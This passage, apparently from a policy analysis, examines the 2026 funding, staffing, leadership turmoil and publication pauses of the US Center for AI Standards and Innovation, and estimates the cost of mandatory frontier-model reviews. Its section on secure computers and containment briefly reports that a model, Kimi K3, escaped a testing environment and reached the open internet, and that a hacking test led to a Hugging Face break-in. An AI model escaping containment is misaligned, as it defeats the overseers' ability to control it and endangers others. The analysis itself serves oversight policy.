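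Published figures for the Center's budget range from $10 million to $15 million, mainly because they count different things. Congress provided $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the same figure. Transformer counted about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies replace old computer systems. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the Center's base funding as $11 million.

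The $10 million is the best guide to what the Center can expect each year, since the loan will run out. But NIST could have spent less than that on the Center, because the 2026 spending agreement, as quoted by the website Federal Budget IQ, gave it "up to" $10 million out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work.

The administration requested another $16 million for fiscal 2027, which would bring the total to $27 million. Of the increase, $11 million would pay for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

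The same request would cut funding for most of NIST's other research. Biotechnology would lose 35% and cybersecurity about 5%, although biological threats and hacking are two of the main dangers the Center tests for. The House version of the spending bill would give NIST's research account $725 million, excluding community projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is slightly less than the administration requested and $119 million less than in 2026, so any increase for the Center would probably come out of the budgets of NIST's other laboratories.

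Congress has been more generous to the office that enforces export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $414.2 million for the office, about 15 times what the administration wants for the Center.

Fiscal 2027 began on October 1 without a final budget. A temporary spending measure due to expire on December 11 was still funding the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such measures usually keep agencies' funding at the previous year's level, so the Center had probably received none of the proposed increase by early December.

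| Annual amount | What it would pay for | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | The Center at its 2026 level | Temporary spending measure in force |
| $20 million | The Center under the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Approved by the House Science Committee |
| $27 million | The Center with more rapid testing | Requested by the administration |
| $67 million to $155 million | The enlarged center, "CAISI+" | Proposed in a Federation of American Scientists memo |
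| $100 million | The Center under the Great American AI Act | In a discussion draft |

The bills would only authorize these amounts. Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill, and it often provides less than it has authorized.

The $20 million in H.R. 9363 is the most its sponsors could include because, according to Transformer, a procedural rule stops such a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the Center will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the Center would need. Transformer's sources said the ceiling had stopped the larger amendments before they were formally introduced. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee,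 said she would have supported the $100 million.

### How UK AISI compares

The Associated Press put the Center's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, and Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times the Center's funding. The two ratios are fairly consistent, given the different figures for the Center's budget. At $10 million, the first ratio implies about $80 million for UK AISI, and at $15 million, the second implies almost $90 million.

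UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the Center, according to Transformer. NIST's whole AI program, including the Center, had 93 positions in fiscal 2026.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent safety documents credit UK AISI, but not the Center, with finding vulnerabilities. A larger staff at UK AISI would help explain the difference, since more testers can try more attacks. But developers choose which findings to credit, and UK AISI may have had better access to some of the models. The Center found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which suggests that it doesn't lack skill.

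UK AISI also appears to have more influence within its government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was once chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Congress could match UK AISI's budget without giving the Center similar connections.

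### What a mandate would demand

Suppose a mandate covered five developers, the number above the revenue threshold in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, and each submitted a model every two months. That would make 30 reviews a year. The average number under way at any time would be

reviews per year × days per review ÷ 365

On average, about 2.5 reviews would be under way at once if each took 30 days, and about 5 if each took 60. If models arrived at random, testers would have five or more 30-day reviews to handle at once about 10% of the time. Developers sometimes release models in response to one another, which could make the busy periods worse.

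The Center has already worked at about this rate. It had done 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements in August 2024. But some of those evaluations may have been brief, and a compulsory review would have to meet a deadline and survive a legal challenge.

A rough estimate of the cost depends on several assumptions:

- ten testers work on each review for its whole length;
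- for every tester, the agency needs one other person to build tests, run computers or manage the work;
- each person costs $200,000 a year in pay and benefits, about the average for the new staff in NIST's 2027 request;
- each model makes ten attempts at each of 20 long exercises, using 100 million tokens per attempt, which is UK AISI's limit for its network attacks;
- a million tokens cost $10.

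With 30-day reviews, the agency would need about 49 people, at a cost of nearly $10 million a year. Each review would use 20 billion tokens and cost $200,000 in computing, or $6 million a year for 30 reviews. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the total.

| Assumption changed | Staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (basic case) | 49 | $16 million |
| Reviews last 60 days | 99 | $26 million |
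| 20 testers work on each review | 99 | $26 million |
| Each person costs $500,000 | 49 | $31 million |
| Developers submit 60 models a year | 99 | $32 million |
| Models make 100 attempts at each exercise | 49 | $70 million |
| All five changes | 395 | $317 million |

The number of attempts matters most because it could rise tenfold, while the other factors are more likely to double or triple. Ten attempts may be enough to confirm that a model can carry out an attack, but showing that its success rate is below a legal limit could take a hundred. Congress could therefore save a lot of money by basing rules on demonstrated attacks instead of precise scores. It could also require developers to provide the computing for free, which would move most of that cost off the public budget.

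The cost estimate for the basic case is probably too low. NIST's proposed $16 million increase would pay for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year, or about $640,000 each, including equipment, contracts and other expenses. At that rate, 49 people would cost about $32 million. The estimate also leaves out a secure computing facility. The Federation of American Scientists memo estimated that setting up its enlarged center, which would include such a facility, would cost $155 million to $275 million.

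A budget of $30 million to $100 million a year therefore seems reasonable for 30 serious reviews, depending mainly on how certain the results have to be. The $20 million in H.R. 9363 would improve the current voluntary system but would probably not fund a mandate of this size.

### Pay, hiring and conflicts of interest

NIST's request lists 34 new posts for the Center. Apart from three administrative jobs, each has a salary of $143,913 or $169,279. Only two of the 34 are for specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expected the posts to provide the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year, presumably because filling them would take time.

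Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government has trouble recruiting testing experts because they can easily earn more at private companies. He wanted the Center to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty" in government. These would bring in people who know the latest models, but the Center would keep losing experienced testers. A tester who hoped to join OpenAI in two years would also have a reason to avoid offending it.

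Hiring experts from developers creates a similar problem. Federal law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and ethics rules usually bar new employees from matters involving a recent employer for a year unless the agency gives permission. A former Anthropic engineer who still owned shares might have to sell them before testing a Claude model, and perhaps before testing a close competitor's. Because there are so few frontier developers, these rules could exclude several of the best testers from the same review.

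The government could waive some restrictions, but a developer that received a bad result could then accuse the tester of favoring a competitor. Publishing each waiver and having a second tester repeat the important findings would help. Hiring more people from universities and independent testing groups would reduce the problem, though many of them have worked for developers too.

Security clearances would slow hiring further. Investigations can take months, and the government normally grants clearances only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. The Center could borrow cleared specialists for some tests, but it would still need a few cleared employees of its own to understand the specialists' findings. It would have to start the clearance process for those employees well before the first compulsory review.

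### Secure computers, containment and buildings

The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends starting early on the secure computers it proposes, because they would take a long time to build. Until they were ready, the Center would have to run its deepest tests of the most capable models on the developer's computers, where the developer might be able to watch or limit the tests.

The Center would also have to keep dangerous tests contained. The Hugging Face break-in began during a hacking test at OpenAI, and outside testers have had trouble too. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Kimi K3 had escaped a testing environment in August and reached the open internet. A larger testing program would create more opportunities for such an escape.

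Isolated networks would reduce the risk, but someone also has to watch the alerts and have the authority to stop a test. Keeping one person on duty around the clock requires four or five employees. The estimate above doesn't include a dedicated monitoring team. The Center would also need clear rules about when to stop a test.

NIST's buildings are in poor condition, and the memo cites reports that its offices are "crumbling". Congress provided $128 million in 2026 to repair and upgrade major facilities, $40 million more than in 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The administration's 2027 request would cut this to $87.8 million. Congress could put the secure computers elsewhere, but the Center's staff would still need somewhere to do classified work.

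### Leadership and publication in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the Center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company. Other experts from Anthropic now have reason to doubt they would keep a senior job there.

Chris Fall succeeded Burns. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website describing the Center's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason.

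The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials had told the Center to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report and said the pause would last while the government implemented the president's June order on AI. Later accounts made the halt sound complete. The Associated Press, for example, wrote in November that the Center had stopped publishing its research.

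But NIST released the Center's assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI later that month. Both models are Chinese. Officials most likely exempted security assessments of foreign models or approved these two individually. The Associated Press's description fits the following months better, since the Center's page featured nothing newer in late November. The agencies had finished the main testing framework required by the June order by August 1, so that work no longer seems a good reason for a pause.

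The Center seems to have stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna cited a report that the Center's latest evaluations of these models left out both subjects, which its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had covered. The AI Action Plan had directed the Center to research these subjects and publish the results "as appropriate". The public lost less information about American models than the word "halt" suggests, because all the evaluations NIST had published in the previous year were of Chinese models. Still, the pause made the Center less likely to publish anything about Mythos, Fable or GPT-5.6.

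Concern about the halt came from both parties. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked on June 26 that the Center be allowed to publish its research "to the extent possible". In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and had already exposed security flaws in Chinese models. Budd addressed the letter to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, evidently thinking that the two White House officials could settle the matter. He only copied in Lutnick, whose department houses the Center.

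Fall left in July after about three months. The Associated Press reported that he resigned. Khanna also called it a resignation, but elsewhere in the same letter he cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the Center. In early November the Center still had no permanent leader.

In a letter of August 13, Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted web section and the limits on publication. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), sent that month, Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified account, within 30 days, of how officials assess frontier models and restrict access to them. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the Center.

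### Working closer to the White House

The plan to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House became public in October. According to CNA, a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the Center's leadership needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November the Associated Press described only an informal reporting line to a White House office, and it is unclear whether the formal move had taken place by then.

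The White House's explanation is plausible, because the Center's tests seem to have had little influence on the June decision about Anthropic's models. Closer ties might also bring the Center more money, as some people told the Associated Press. Kratsios had already told Congress that the Center could "certainly benefit from more resources".

Britain's experience offers some support for this view. UK AISI moved into the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet in July 2026 and has continued to publish critical findings about American models, which suggests that an institute can work close to a head of government and still report bad news.

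The American arrangement is more worrying because the White House had already removed a director within days, and administration officials had paused the Center's reports. An informal reporting line also leaves little record if an adviser asks for a change to a finding. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that the president's AI task force has no statutory authority. The Center has none either, so a future president could rearrange both without asking Congress.

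Closer ties to the White House might make it harder for the Center to get money. The White House can request a larger budget, but Congress has to approve it, and members may be reluctant to pay for evaluations they cannot see. The Center would be more convincing if it published a finding that embarrassed the administration or a company the administration favored.

### Remedies

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in late June that the House Science Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the bill to codify the Center. Greater stability might help the Center recruit. But codification alone would not have saved Burns's job or prevented the pause in June, because the administration can dismiss the head of a statutory office and withhold its reports unless the law forbids it.

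A duty to publish would deal with the pause more directly. Congress could require the Center to publish a summary of each evaluation within, say, 60 days of the model's release. The Center could withhold classified material and details of unfixed flaws, and send the full report to congressional committees. This duty might make companies less willing to share models under voluntary agreements, but that would matter less if testing were compulsory. Officials could still avoid an awkward report by ordering no test, so the law would also have to specify which models the Center must examine.

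A fixed term for the director would give weaker protection. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. Congress could require a good reason for dismissal, though the Supreme Court has narrowed its power to impose such limits. A president may ignore even a requirement to notify Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A career deputy with legal authority to sign and release reports might do more to keep the Center working after a director left.

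Fees on developers could pay for much of the testing. Drug companies help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. If five developers split an annual budget of $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which is less than three hours of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year.

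A charge for each review would encourage developers to submit fewer, larger updates. A levy based on revenue would avoid that and cost smaller developers less. The law would have to require companies to pay the fee whatever the test result, or the Center would have a reason to please the companies that fund it. Fees would be risky under the voluntary system, because a company unhappy with a report could withdraw. Congress could also reduce the Center's other funding as the fees came in, leaving it no better off.

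Special hiring rules would address the shortage of testers. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes faster hiring, higher federal pay scales and retention bonuses. In the estimate above, raising the cost per person from $200,000 to $500,000 adds $15 million a year, much less than the $54 million in computing needed to raise the number of attempts from ten to 100. Good testers might also find a dangerous ability in fewer attempts. Congress would have to write the higher pay into law or exempt the Center from the normal limits.

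The memo also recommends several years of funding under the Center's own budget line, so NIST could not spend the money elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review the Center after three years. The review would give Congress some protection against paying for tests that nobody used.

The memo allows more than 18 months for the Center to reach full capacity. If Congress passed a mandate and funded it in July 2027, the Center might not be ready for a full program of compulsory reviews until 2029. If the law required reviews sooner, the Center would have to start with fewer models or less thorough tests.
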